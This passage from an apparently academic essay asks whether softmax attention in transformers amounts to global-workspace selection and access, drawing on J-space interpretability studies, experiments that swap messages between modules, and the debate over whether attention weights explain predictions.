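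He and Wu also tested whether the modules use the messages they receive. In one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu ran the model on the first input but replaced the object module's message with the one from the second. The output would be "room" if the location module ignored the message, "kitchen" if it merely passed on a finished answer, and "hospital" if it combined "Bill" with its own records. Over 2,048 such cases, the model gave the combined answer 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% without the swap.

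When He and Wu fixed all five weights at one fifth, which removes the competition but keeps the broadcast, the modules still combined the shared message with their own records. With only four senders, a mixture can evidently carry every message well enough for the other modules to use it. Competition for access becomes necessary only when the store can't hold everything, so showing that a content is widely available doesn't show that it won a competition.

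### The argument against equating attention with access

These networks help to state precisely why winning in an attention head differs from entering a workspace:

1. Workspace contents compete for a resource that all the consumers share.
2. In softmax attention, positions compete separately for each query in each head.
3. Winning one of these contests excludes nothing from another.
4. So softmax attention is not, by itself, competition for workspace access.

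The second premise involves a very large number of contests. Suppose a model has 80 layers with 64 heads each and processes a text of 1,000 tokens. Each head runs one contest per token, so there are 80 × 64 × 1,000, or 5.12 million, contests. With a causal mask, the 5,120 contests at the first token each have only one candidate. In the global workspace, there would be one contest at a time.

**A common resource.** *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) illustrates the first premise with an experiment in which people watched a video and counted the passes made by one basketball team. Many of them did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. According to global workspace theory, the gorilla lost the competition to enter the workspace, which made it unavailable to many processes at once, so these viewers could neither report it nor deliberately act on it.

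Some versions of the theory let several contents into the workspace together. The premise still holds, because several contents can compete for several places that all the consumers share. Goyal and colleagues compare their slots to human working memory, which they say has fewer than ten. The premise also holds when only part of a content enters, if that part becomes available to every consumer.

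The premise would fail if a content could have access to some consumers and not to others. A win in one attention head could then count as access to a single consumer. But by that standard, almost any signal that reaches another part of a system has some access, including the visual information in blindsight, and the theory would lose the contrast it is meant to explain.

He and Wu measured the broad kind of availability in a variant of their model with three receivers, which had information on people's locations, colors and access rights. Replacing one message about who held an object switched all three to the appropriate new answers at once in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the replacement. A single attention weight can't have such an effect directly, because only one position in one head uses it.

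**Separate contests.** The count of 5.12 million contests may exaggerate how divided the competition is. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position, and only the 5,120 contests for that position's queries add information to that vector. In the last layer, only 64 of the 64,000 contests affect the next token.

In earlier layers, the contests at other positions matter because they help form the keys and values that the last position later reads. Even the last position alone involves 5,120 separate contests rather than a single one.

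The attention heads' results all go to the residual stream at the last position. They compete there in a limited way, because the model rescales the whole vector before each layer reads it, so a larger contribution leaves the others with a smaller share. This is the closest thing the standard design has to a shared resource, but the softmax in the heads doesn't allocate it.

The third premise, no exclusion, is strictly true within a layer, where the contests don't affect one another. A win for "chicken" can change the weights in later layers, but that change can help "road" as easily as hurt it.

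Different heads might still have the same winner. If every head at the last position read only "chicken", then "road" would in practice be excluded from what that position reads. This wouldn't show that the contests were connected, because heads that read the same vectors can reach the same result independently. To test for a connection, we would have to change the winner in some heads and see whether it changed in the others. The third premise therefore describes how the mechanism works, but doesn't establish how heads behave after training.

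The argument supports its conclusion as long as the conclusion includes the words "by itself". He and Wu's model uses softmax to run a workspace competition, so the same function can do either job depending on what it connects. Separate competitions across many layers of a transformer might also produce something like a common competition, but that would need its own evidence.

### Positions are not contents

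Softmax attention and selection for a global workspace differ in what competes as well as in what the winner gets. In attention, positions in the text compete, so a fact carried by ten positions enters each softmax ten times. At temperature 1, if the ten scores are equal, this has the same effect as adding $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, to the score of a single position.

The position with the largest weight can therefore carry content that gets less weight in total. Suppose ten positions carry one fact and each scores 1, while a single position carries another fact and scores 3. The single position gets a weight of 0.42 and each of the ten gets 0.06. But the ten together get 0.58, so the head gives more weight to the repeated fact.

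A single position can also carry many contents, such as a word's meaning and its role in the sentence, and one attention weight applies to all of them. The head's value matrix may pass on only some of them, but that filter is the same for every query and involves no competition between the contents. Other contents, such as the claim that the chicken didn't cross the road, depend on several words and have no position of their own.

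A system can have a workspace even if the same content enters the competition more than once. In the Conscious Turing Machine, ten processors could submit the same content, and its chance of winning would be the sum of their chances. In the neuronal theory, neurons that support the same content strengthen one another, so extra support should also help. The larger difference is that a workspace competition puts a content in the store, whereas a softmax produces a list of weights on positions. In Goyal and colleagues' transformer version of a workspace, positions also compete, but each slot then holds a new vector that combines what the winning positions wrote.

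### What a checklist for a workspace requires

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) turns several theories of consciousness into lists of indicators to look for in AI systems. The first indicator for global workspace theory is a set of specialized systems that can work in parallel. The workspace must also have limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck and requires selective attention to determine what gets through. Its contents must be broadcast to all the specialized systems. Finally, attention must depend on the AI system's current state, so that the AI system can use the workspace to consult one specialized system after another on a complex task.

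They assume for this purpose that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that not everyone accepts this assumption. The dispute matters less for access consciousness, which Block defines by what a representation does in a system.

An attention head clearly meets part of the list's requirements, because it selects, and its selection depends on the current state through a query computed from a vector that earlier layers have updated. The bottleneck and the broadcast are harder to find. Butlin and colleagues considered the residual stream as a possible workspace, but doubted that its capacity is limited in the way the theory requires. A layer's output to the residual stream also reaches only later layers, so earlier ones can't use it in the same pass.

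Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their own comparison of designs. They conclude that Goyal and colleagues' network writes to a workspace, reads from it and has a bottleneck, and that an ordinary image transformer has none of these features. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses six markers. Separate softmax contests don't on their own provide two of them, capacity limitation and coordinated selection.

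A network can also have the parts on such a list without using them. He and Wu trained two more models with four modules and a competitive broadcast, but let one module read all the records and let the output draw on the workspace directly. The models answered every test question correctly. When He and Wu set everything the modules received from the broadcast to zero, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. Replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed no answers. A message in these models could win the competition and reach every module, but no module relied on it in reasoning, so winning and being broadcast did not amount to access in Block's sense.

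## Whether many local contests produce one model-wide selection

Because later layers use the output of earlier ones, the separate selections made by attention heads could converge until most of the model uses the same content. Mathematicians have studied this possibility in simplified transformers, and interpretability researchers have looked for a similar outcome in trained ones.

### What happens when attention repeats

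*The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as moving particles and depth as time. Each token's vector moves towards a weighted average of the value vectors it attends to, and this changes the attention weights for the next step. In a Hopfield network one state moves among fixed patterns, whereas here the patterns move too.

*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) uses an equation of this kind for models with a causal mask. All vectors keep a length of 1, and the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ moves according to

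$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, V x_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} \propto e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot A x_j}$$

Here $V$ is the value matrix, $A$ combines the query and key matrices, $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, and $P_i$ removes any motion that would change the vector's length.

Geshkovski and colleagues prove that tokens gather around limiting objects whose locations depend on the initial tokens. If each token is a single number instead of a vector, the table of attention weights approaches a "low-rank Boolean matrix". Its entries are all 0 or 1, so each position reads one token, and its low rank means that many positions read the same few tokens, called leaders. With a rank-2 matrix, every position in a text of 1,000 tokens would read one of the same two tokens.

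*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) proves that in several other settings all tokens end up at a single point. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* finds that with a causal mask, tokens can instead settle at two opposite points.

However, sharper attention makes each local contest more decisive, which can slow convergence in this simplified model. With two tokens at right angles, no mask, and $V$ and $A$ leaving vectors unchanged, each token gives the other a weight of $1/(1+e^{\beta})$. At $\beta = 1$ the weight is 0.27, and the angle between the tokens initially closes by 0.54 radians per unit of time. At $\beta = 9$ the weight is about 0.0001, and the angle closes 2,200 times more slowly, or by about one degree over 80 units of time. Each token then gives nearly all its weight to itself, so the two barely move towards each other. *A mathematical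 perspective on Transformers* also finds that the rate of convergence can fall in proportion to $e^{-\beta}$, and predicts that tokens will linger in metastable groups.

Real transformers also don't meet the proofs' assumptions. The proofs describe the limit as time goes to infinity, Geshkovski and colleagues use the same weights at every depth, and the equation above has one head and no feedforward part. A language model has a limited number of layers, each with its own weights, and its feedforward parts can separate vectors that attention has drawn together. Attention sinks may slow the mixing further.

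A single cluster would make the vectors at every position identical, removing the kind of differences that specialists in a global workspace keep. Those specialists receive the same message but can use it in different ways because each has its own knowledge. A few leaders that many positions attend to would be closer to a workspace, because the positions attending to them could still differ. The theory shows that separate softmax contests can produce agreement without a shared denominator, but it leaves open whether trained models reach a useful agreement.

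### Finding what a model is poised to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, identifies the J-space with a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position and at later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

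In this formula, $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts separates a general disposition to say a word from the use of a vector in one context. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns final vectors into vocabulary scores gives one direction, called a J-lens vector, for each token. The J-space consists of the vectors that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can form with non-negative weights.

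The lens can detect content that the model doesn't write. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. "Orange" was the top word in the readout at a range of layers, though it was unrelated to the sentence.

They also tested whether these directions affect what the model reports. Only 6 to 7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation lay in the J-space. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers 59% of the time. When they swapped the remaining part, rescaled to the same size, it did so 5% of the time. Entry to the J-space is therefore a reasonable stand-in for workspace access, at least where access means availability for report.

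The task affects what enters the J-space. In one example, the model read the same passage after two different questions. When it had to give the next word's part of speech, the word "adjective" appeared in the J-space readout at three positions. The word didn't appear when the model had to give only the next word, although the model answered with an adjective and so was still using that information.

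### A mixture of two countries

To look for a threshold, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model inputs that lay between two countries. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's input vector with the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the vectors for the two countries. They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At every layer they measured how far the residual stream at that position had moved from its state for pure B, scored as 0, to its state for pure A, scored as 1.

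In the early layers this score rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38 (38% of the way through the model), it stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched abruptly at some value of $\alpha$. Readouts from the Jacobian lens become coherent at about the same depth, but the score doesn't use the lens, so the lens can't have created the switch. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the measurement to the J-space, the switch became sharp at a somewhat earlier layer.

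A single pass through the layers can produce such a switch without a recurrent loop. Suppose each layer squares the odds between the two countries. A 60 to 40 split becomes 69 to 31 after one layer, 84 to 16 after two, 96 to 4 after three and 99.8 to 0.2 after four. The lead grows from layer to layer, much as it grows over time in a circuit with inhibition.

But the softmax in an attention head can't select directly between these two countries, because both are in one vector at one position and so get the same weight. Attention could still contribute indirectly. That vector affects the query at its position, which influences which earlier words a head attends to, and those words may fit one country better than the other. The feedforward layers could also increase the difference between the two without attention.

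The measurement also covers only the position of the mixed word, so it doesn't show whether later positions that attend to that word end up representing the same country. The experiment is good evidence for a threshold within one residual stream, but not for a selection that holds throughout the model.

### A limit at each position

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much the J-space holds by reconstructing the residual stream from J-lens vectors. They added vectors until another one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The median number of vectors was close to zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle layers. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions did.

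Twenty-five active vectors may not represent 25 separate ideas. To count ideas, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 at any layer in the middle band.

| Type of list | Words present at a comma |
|---|---|
| Unrelated words | About six of those read so far, however long the list gets |
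| Words from one category | Nearly all 80 after the first few items, including words still to come |
| A new category every 20 words | Words from the current category; the old ones leave within a few words of the change |

At any single layer, only one or two of the unrelated words were present. The long lists of related words reflect a shared category more than separate memories, since the readout already included "whale" and "ocean" when the model had read only "shark". Within a category, words stayed present long after the model had read them, so the arrival of a new category cleared them, rather than the passage of time. This is the study's best evidence that contents displace one another.

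However, the count uses ranks, which are relative, like softmax weights. An animal can drop out of the top 25 because color words have risen above it, even if its vector is as strong as before. Ranking can't explain why only six unrelated words were present, since six is well below 25, and Gurnee and colleagues found the same overall pattern with other cut-offs. But it could exaggerate how completely a new category removes an old one.

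"Removes" is also a loose description, because every comma has its own residual stream. When a color follows eight animals, the model fills a new stream at a new position, mostly with colors, rather than deleting the animals from a common store. The causal mask keeps the earlier streams unchanged, so heads with full attention can still read the animals from any later position whenever a query matches them. In the attentional blink, by contrast, a letter fades if its processing is delayed too long.

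The limit therefore applies at each position and layer. If 1,000 positions each had 25 active vectors, the layer would have 25,000 in all. These results don't show that the total is limited to what one workspace could hold.

Positions agree to some extent. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the top word in the readout is more likely to stay the same from one position to the next than it would be if the positions were shuffled. This could come from a selection that the positions share, or from separate selections that agree because neighboring positions read almost the same text.

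### Whether the threshold amounts to ignition

Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether entry to the J-space resembles ignition. Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary while the study was still changing, and marked the passages that they added in response to new results. Their first judgement was that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", and they proposed three tests:

- Vary the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of an image, and check whether its J-space representation switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond gradually.
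- Present stimuli exactly at the threshold and look for two distinct groups of responses.
- Ask the model to hold two concepts at once and look for interference between them.

In their later notes, they accept that the J-space quickly reaches an all-or-none representation of one possibility when the input is ambiguous. They also note that the model does moderately worse at arithmetic when it has to hold a concept in mind. They conclude that the system has limited capacity but are unsure whether its limits resemble human ones.

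The mixture of countries only partly meets the first proposal. Raising $\alpha$ strengthens one country and weakens the other, so there is always a candidate to select. A system that picked the better-supported of the two would switch abruptly even without a threshold for entry. Varying an image's contrast would test for an absolute threshold, because it changes the strength of one content that has no competitor.

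The second proposal is hard to carry out because a model given the same input computes the same activations each time, apart from rounding. Sergent and colleagues found two groups of responses when the same person heard the same sound repeatedly. Gurnee and colleagues also found two groups at the most ambiguous mixtures, but these came from different prompts. A close equivalent of the Sergent experiment in a language model would need random noise in the input or in the layers.

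Dehaene and Naccache also doubt that the J-space holds 25 separate contents, since several tokens can describe one scene. They think it may hold a single "state of mind" or a context in Baars's sense. Such contexts bias the competition without competing themselves, so the J-space could include things that influence a selection as well as things that have won one.

### Steepness over layers

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, proposes a single number for how abruptly information emerges in a model. Rahbar trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the residual stream at each layer of 12 models to recover features such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Rahbar also weakened the input by masking tokens, at six levels from fully masked to intact. The index is the steepness of an S-shaped curve fitted to the probes' accuracy across layers, averaged over tasks and masking levels.

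| Model | Type | Steepness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary transformer | 204.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Ordinary transformer | 157.9 |
| GPT-2 Small | Ordinary transformer | 104.7 |
| Pythia 70M | Ordinary transformer | 60.5 |
| Huginn-3.5B, over layers | Looped transformer | 111.0 |
| Huginn-3.5B, over loops | Looped transformer | 234.8 |
| Mamba 1.4B | No attention | 111.5 |
| Mamba 2.8B | No attention | 78.9 |

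When Rahbar shuffled the probes' training labels, the average steepness on intact input fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index responds to real information about language. Ordinary transformers averaged 130.0 and the Mamba models 68.7. Rahbar attributes the difference to broadcasting by attention.

This difference is weaker evidence than it appears. Mamba 1.4B scored higher than two of the nine ordinary transformers. The Mamba average is also lower than both Mamba models' scores, which is impossible if it averages the two. According to the paper, the averages come from pooling individual curves, but pooling the same curves couldn't give this result either. 23% of the curves also reached the maximum steepness of 300, many of them at low input levels where the probes were close to guessing. Without those curves, the averages are 77.2 and 36.4, so a difference remains.

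The larger problem is that this index measures an abrupt change across layers, whereas the neuronal theory predicts one as a stimulus gets stronger. A feature could become readable suddenly at one layer and still respond gradually to the strength of the input. Rahbar had predicted steeper curves for stronger inputs, but several models' curves were steepest at low or intermediate strength. The index may be useful for comparing how models process language, but it doesn't test for a workspace threshold.

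### Models that loop

A standard transformer never feeds a result back into the same competition, but a looped one comes close because it applies the same layers repeatedly. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two such models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn has two initial layers, a core of four layers that was repeated 16 times in their tests, and two final layers. Both developed a J-space-like workspace whose contents the models could verbalize and the researchers could steer.

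In Huginn, however, the number of active concepts stayed flat over the repetitions and changed in a single step when the vectors left the loop. This gives no sign of a workspace igniting partway through. Rahbar's steepness of 234.8 for the same model need not conflict with this result, because Rahbar's probes detect whether information is present, while Wang and Reid count concepts that the model is poised to report. A linguistic feature can become readable abruptly without an abrupt change in the number of those concepts.

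Looping didn't clearly produce a self-sustaining winner in either model. Huginn keeps a content over all 16 repetitions, but Wang and Reid found that it continually recomputes the content from the input, which it receives again at each repetition. Ouro rebuilds its contents in every loop. In a question about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens could carry the concept of Italy forward within a loop but not into the next one, although both loops represented it. An edit to Ouro's workspace has to continue through all the remaining loops, because each loop tends to restore the original content.

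This restoration stabilizes the content, which is part of what ignition does in the brain. But the stability could come from an input that is still present. A better test of self-sustaining activity would remove the input partway through the loops and measure how long the content lasts.

### What might do the selecting

None of these experiments identifies what brings a content into the J-space, so they can't show that softmax attention selects it. The feedforward blocks are at least as plausible a candidate. Gurnee and colleagues passed single directions through the next feedforward block and compared the size of the outputs. In the middle layers, the output for J-lens vectors was up to about ten times as large as for random directions. In earlier layers, there was almost no difference. A threshold needs this kind of amplification, which happens at each position without a contest between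 positions. The measurement is approximate because a direction normally enters the block along with everything else in the residual stream.

Huang and Wang built a version of the Jacobian lens for vision-language models, which process both images and text. They found that questions affect which concepts from an image are accessible in the language part of the model. Concepts became accessible early in training, but the models learned to reliably select the ones a question was about only later. If these models use softmax attention throughout, as standard transformers do, then softmax alone is not enough for selective access. Training must also shape what the queries match and how later layers use the result.

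He and Wu found more direct evidence that attention can determine which content a model uses. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, on a task in which it generates a name and later looks up that name in a table of codes. When they replaced the name's internal representation with one from another input, the number of answers that combined the new name with the original table rose from 12 to 71 out of 128.

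They then intervened on the attention weights at the answer's position, in the layers where the model reads the table. The swap had changed the answer in 72 cases. In 70 of them, restoring the old weights undid the change, and installing the new weights without the swap reproduced it. Random weights passed both tests in 2 cases. This is strong evidence that the weights controlled which code the model retrieved.

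The result also suggests how separate contests could select the same content. All the heads at one position form their queries from the same residual stream, so one piece of information in that stream can affect many of them at once. In this experiment, a single name earlier in the text redirected attention over several layers.

But only the answer's position used the name in this test. If the selection were model-wide, replacing the name would redirect many positions that use it for different purposes, and the old name would become unavailable to all of them.

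## Whether attention weights show which contents gained access

He and Wu swapped attention weights and showed that the weights at one position determined which code a language model looked up. More often, people only read the weights, for instance by coloring each word of a text according to the weight it received. If the query at "it" gives "chicken" a weight of 0.9, they may conclude that the model has taken in the chicken, but "taken in" could mean any of four things.

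| Claim | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The head read the position | The weight |
| A particular content moved from that position | What the head added to the residual stream |
| The content changed the output | A different output when we remove or replace the content |
| The content became available for many uses | Matching changes in reports and in several unrelated tasks when we replace the content |

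Each claim can be true while the next one is false. For example, a head can attend to a position but move almost no information from it, as happens with an attention sink.

A head can also move a content without changing the output. If one head adds the information that "it" refers to an animal, and a second head adds the same information from another word, removing the first head's contribution may not change the output.

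Finally, a content can change the output without being available for other uses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model continued texts whose lines all had roughly the same width. It broke its own lines at about the right place, so it was using the number of characters per line, but no numbers appeared in the J-space readout. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. It could bring the count into the J-space when a task called for it, but could break lines without doing so.

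### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with an older type of network, which processes a text word by word in both directions and then applies a single attention layer to the resulting vectors. Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

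They found only weak agreement. One comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the ranking of words by attention weight with their ranking by gradient, which measures the effect of a small change to a word. The average τ was 0.37 for movie reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball.

To test the second expectation, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. The prediction often hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", yet the model gave the same prediction.

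This is possible because the prediction depends on the weights only through one sum. For a yes-or-no task it is

$$\hat y = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t z_t\Big), \qquad z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight and $\theta$ is a learned vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $z$ is −4 for both "waste" and "was" and 1 for a third word. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a sum of −3.75 and a prediction of 0.02. Weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 give exactly the same result.

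A word as neutral as "was" can have a strongly negative $z$ because the network has already mixed information from other words into its vector. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing kept τ low. In a simpler network, where each vector depended on only one word, the average τ for movie reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computes them. Nobody had shown that a trained attention layer would ever produce the alternative weights. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

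They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. On a set of news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal weights for every word. Since the learned weights made so little difference, we learn little about attention by shuffling them on such a task. The difference was larger on hospital records of diabetes, where the score was 0.775 with learned weights and 0.706 with equal weights.

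They then trained a second model, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. It succeeded, although its weights differed less from the first model's than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately. On the movie reviews, an adversary with clearly different weights scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes every word in isolation. The table shows the network's F1 scores on two sets of hospital records and two sets of movie reviews.

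| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary model's weights helped on every task, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were usually poor guides, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take as evidence that the adversary did not learn some of what the ordinary model learned about the data. Another possible explanation is that the adversary stores the meaning of "waste" in its vector for "was". A large weight on "was" would then work for the adversary but mislead a network that receives only the word itself.

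"Attention is not not Explanation" concluded that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible (it makes sense to people) or faithful (it describes how the model reached its prediction). Adversarial weights, which differ from the model's own but give nearly the same prediction, are a problem only for faithfulness. They matter here because a claim about which contents gained access has to be faithful.

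*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) later reported that adversaries were generally harder to find when the original model had also learned to predict masked words. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the trained-adversary method failed to produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. How freely the weights can vary therefore depends on the task and the training.

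### Weighting each value by its length

Kobayashi and colleagues, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), turned to transformers and proposed a different measurement. A head's output at position $i$ is a sum of contributions $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $f$ applies the value and output matrices to the vector $x_j$. They measured the length of each contribution,

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert$$

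This corrects for large weights on short vectors. In the earlier example of a sink with a score of 6, the first token had about 55 times the weight of "chicken". If its transformed vector is a tenth as long as that of "chicken", its contribution is only about 5.5 times as large.

The length of a contribution is a better guide than the attention weight to how much a head moves, but it doesn't identify the content. Suppose the vector at "chicken" is (1, 1), where the first entry marks a noun and the second an animal, and the head's matrices keep only the first entry. With a weight of 0.9, the contribution is (0.9, 0), which is long but contains no information about animals.

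Long contributions can also cancel. If two positions contribute (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), each contribution has a length of 0.5, but they sum to zero and the head adds nothing to the residual stream. Even a contribution that isn't cancelled may have no effect, because later layers may not use its direction in the residual stream.

### What a position holds by the time a head reads it

The mixing that Jain and Wallace suspected in recurrent networks happens in every layer of a transformer. Suppose that in an early layer, a head at "because" gives "chicken" a weight of 0.8. In a later layer, a head at "it" gives "because" a weight of 0.9 and "chicken" only 0.05. Information about "chicken" can still reach "it" through "because", a route with a combined weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so a reader who looked only at the later weights could wrongly conclude that the model ignored "chicken". How much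 of that information reaches "it" also depends on the value and output matrices of both heads.

Some contents don't correspond to any word in the text. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space readout at intermediate layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the intended new answer 70% of the time.

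An attention map of that prompt could show a large weight on "webs" or "animal", but it has no column for "spider" because that word isn't in the prompt. The weights can therefore miss a content that is accessible, as well as suggest that a content is accessible when it isn't.

### Tracing contributions through the layers

Much recent work follows contributions through the network instead of interpreting attention weights on their own. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that once a head's attention weights are fixed, its output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. Researchers can then split the model's computation into paths and estimate how much each contributes. Gurnee and colleagues describe attribution graphs, which combine such estimates into a diagram of how the model produced one output.

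This kind of attribution bears on whether a content changed the output. But if the attention weights are held fixed, the graph leaves out why the head read that position. Gurnee and colleagues also note that such graphs don't show which concepts a vector is generally poised to make the model say. That general disposition is closer to what access requires.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example in which average attention weights were uninformative. The experimenters told a model not to use a certain word and measured its attention weights just before it answered. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases.

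The paper calls attention weights a routing signal and "not a direct indicator of information use". Its evidence is limited, because averages over all heads and layers could hide the effect of a few important heads.

### Retrieval heads

Researchers can avoid that averaging by identifying particular heads and removing them. Wu and colleagues discovered retrieval heads, which copy from the context. When the model writes a token, a retrieval head concentrates its weight on an earlier occurrence of that token. According to *DySCO* (2026), retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of a model's heads.

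To find these heads, researchers hide a short answer in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model for it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains that a head's retrieval score is based on how often it copies this way while the model writes the answer. A head that copies seven of the answer's ten tokens, for example, scores 0.7.

The score still comes from attention weights. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that find relevant text for the model to paraphrase or reason about, and instead selects heads by how much attention goes from a question to the relevant part of the context.

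Removing the heads provides stronger evidence. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), masking the retrieval heads of OLMo-2, an open language model, made its recall collapse completely. Masking the 58 retrieval heads of Qwen2.5 lowered its recall from 1.00 to 0.58. Masking the same number of random heads made no difference in either model, but the task was so easy for Qwen2.5 that a slight impairment might not have shown.

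Random heads can also be a weak control if they come from layers that matter less. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) avoided this by taking its control heads from the same layers as the selected heads. It studied Qwen and Gemma models reasoning step by step about long lists, and it selected the heads on one set of inputs and tested them on another. Removing the selected heads disrupted the models' ability to name the next relevant item more than removing the controls did.

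For these heads, the weights are a useful clue to where the model gets information that affects its answer. Repeating a hidden sentence when asked is also a simple form of report. But the experiments test one use of the retrieved content at a time, and a head that retrieves content for one answer may not make it available for anything else.

### Heads chosen for what they transmit

To find heads that distribute J-space content between positions, Gurnee and colleagues examined $W_{OV}$, the product of a head's value and output matrices, rather than attention weights. $W_{OV}$ determines what the head passes on from any position it reads.

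A broadcast head, as they define it, has to do well on two measures. The first is gain, which compares how strongly the head transmits J-lens vectors $v$ and random directions $r$:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{mean}\,\lVert W_{OV}\,v\rVert}{\text{mean}\,\lVert W_{OV}\,r\rVert}$$

The second measure is label preservation, which tests whether each J-lens vector is still recognizable after passing through the head. For example, the researchers pass the vector for "France" through $W_{OV}$ and rank all the J-lens vectors by their similarity to the result. The score is 1 if "France" comes first and 1/3 if it comes third. They then compare the average score with the average for random directions, so a head that copies everything gets no credit. The broadcast heads are the top 1% of heads in the middle layers, ranked by whichever of the two measures each head does worse on.

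Gurnee and colleagues tested what these heads do by removing their outputs. In one test, they added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the positions of the user's message. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it detected. The model often named the concept at the right point in its answer, without naming it earlier.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads from the same layers removed |
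|---|---|---|
| Rate of reporting the injected concept (0.54 with all heads) | 0.09 | No decrease |
| Share of the top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |

The injected concept starts in the user's message and the report comes later, so attention has to carry the concept from one position to another. The steep fall in reporting is strong evidence that a small group of heads is responsible for much of this transfer. Next-token predictions changed little, which suggests that ordinary text continuation depends much less on those heads.

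The test somewhat favored these heads, because Gurnee and colleagues had chosen them for transmitting J-lens vectors and then injected J-lens vectors. But removing the heads also made the model use less experiential language when it described its own processing without any injection. That reduction was about a third as large as the one from suppressing the J-space itself. It concerns the wording of the descriptions and is not evidence about experience.

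Even at the most affected layers, two thirds of the top J-lens words remained, so other heads must supply some of the J-space content at each position, or the model must compute it there without attention.

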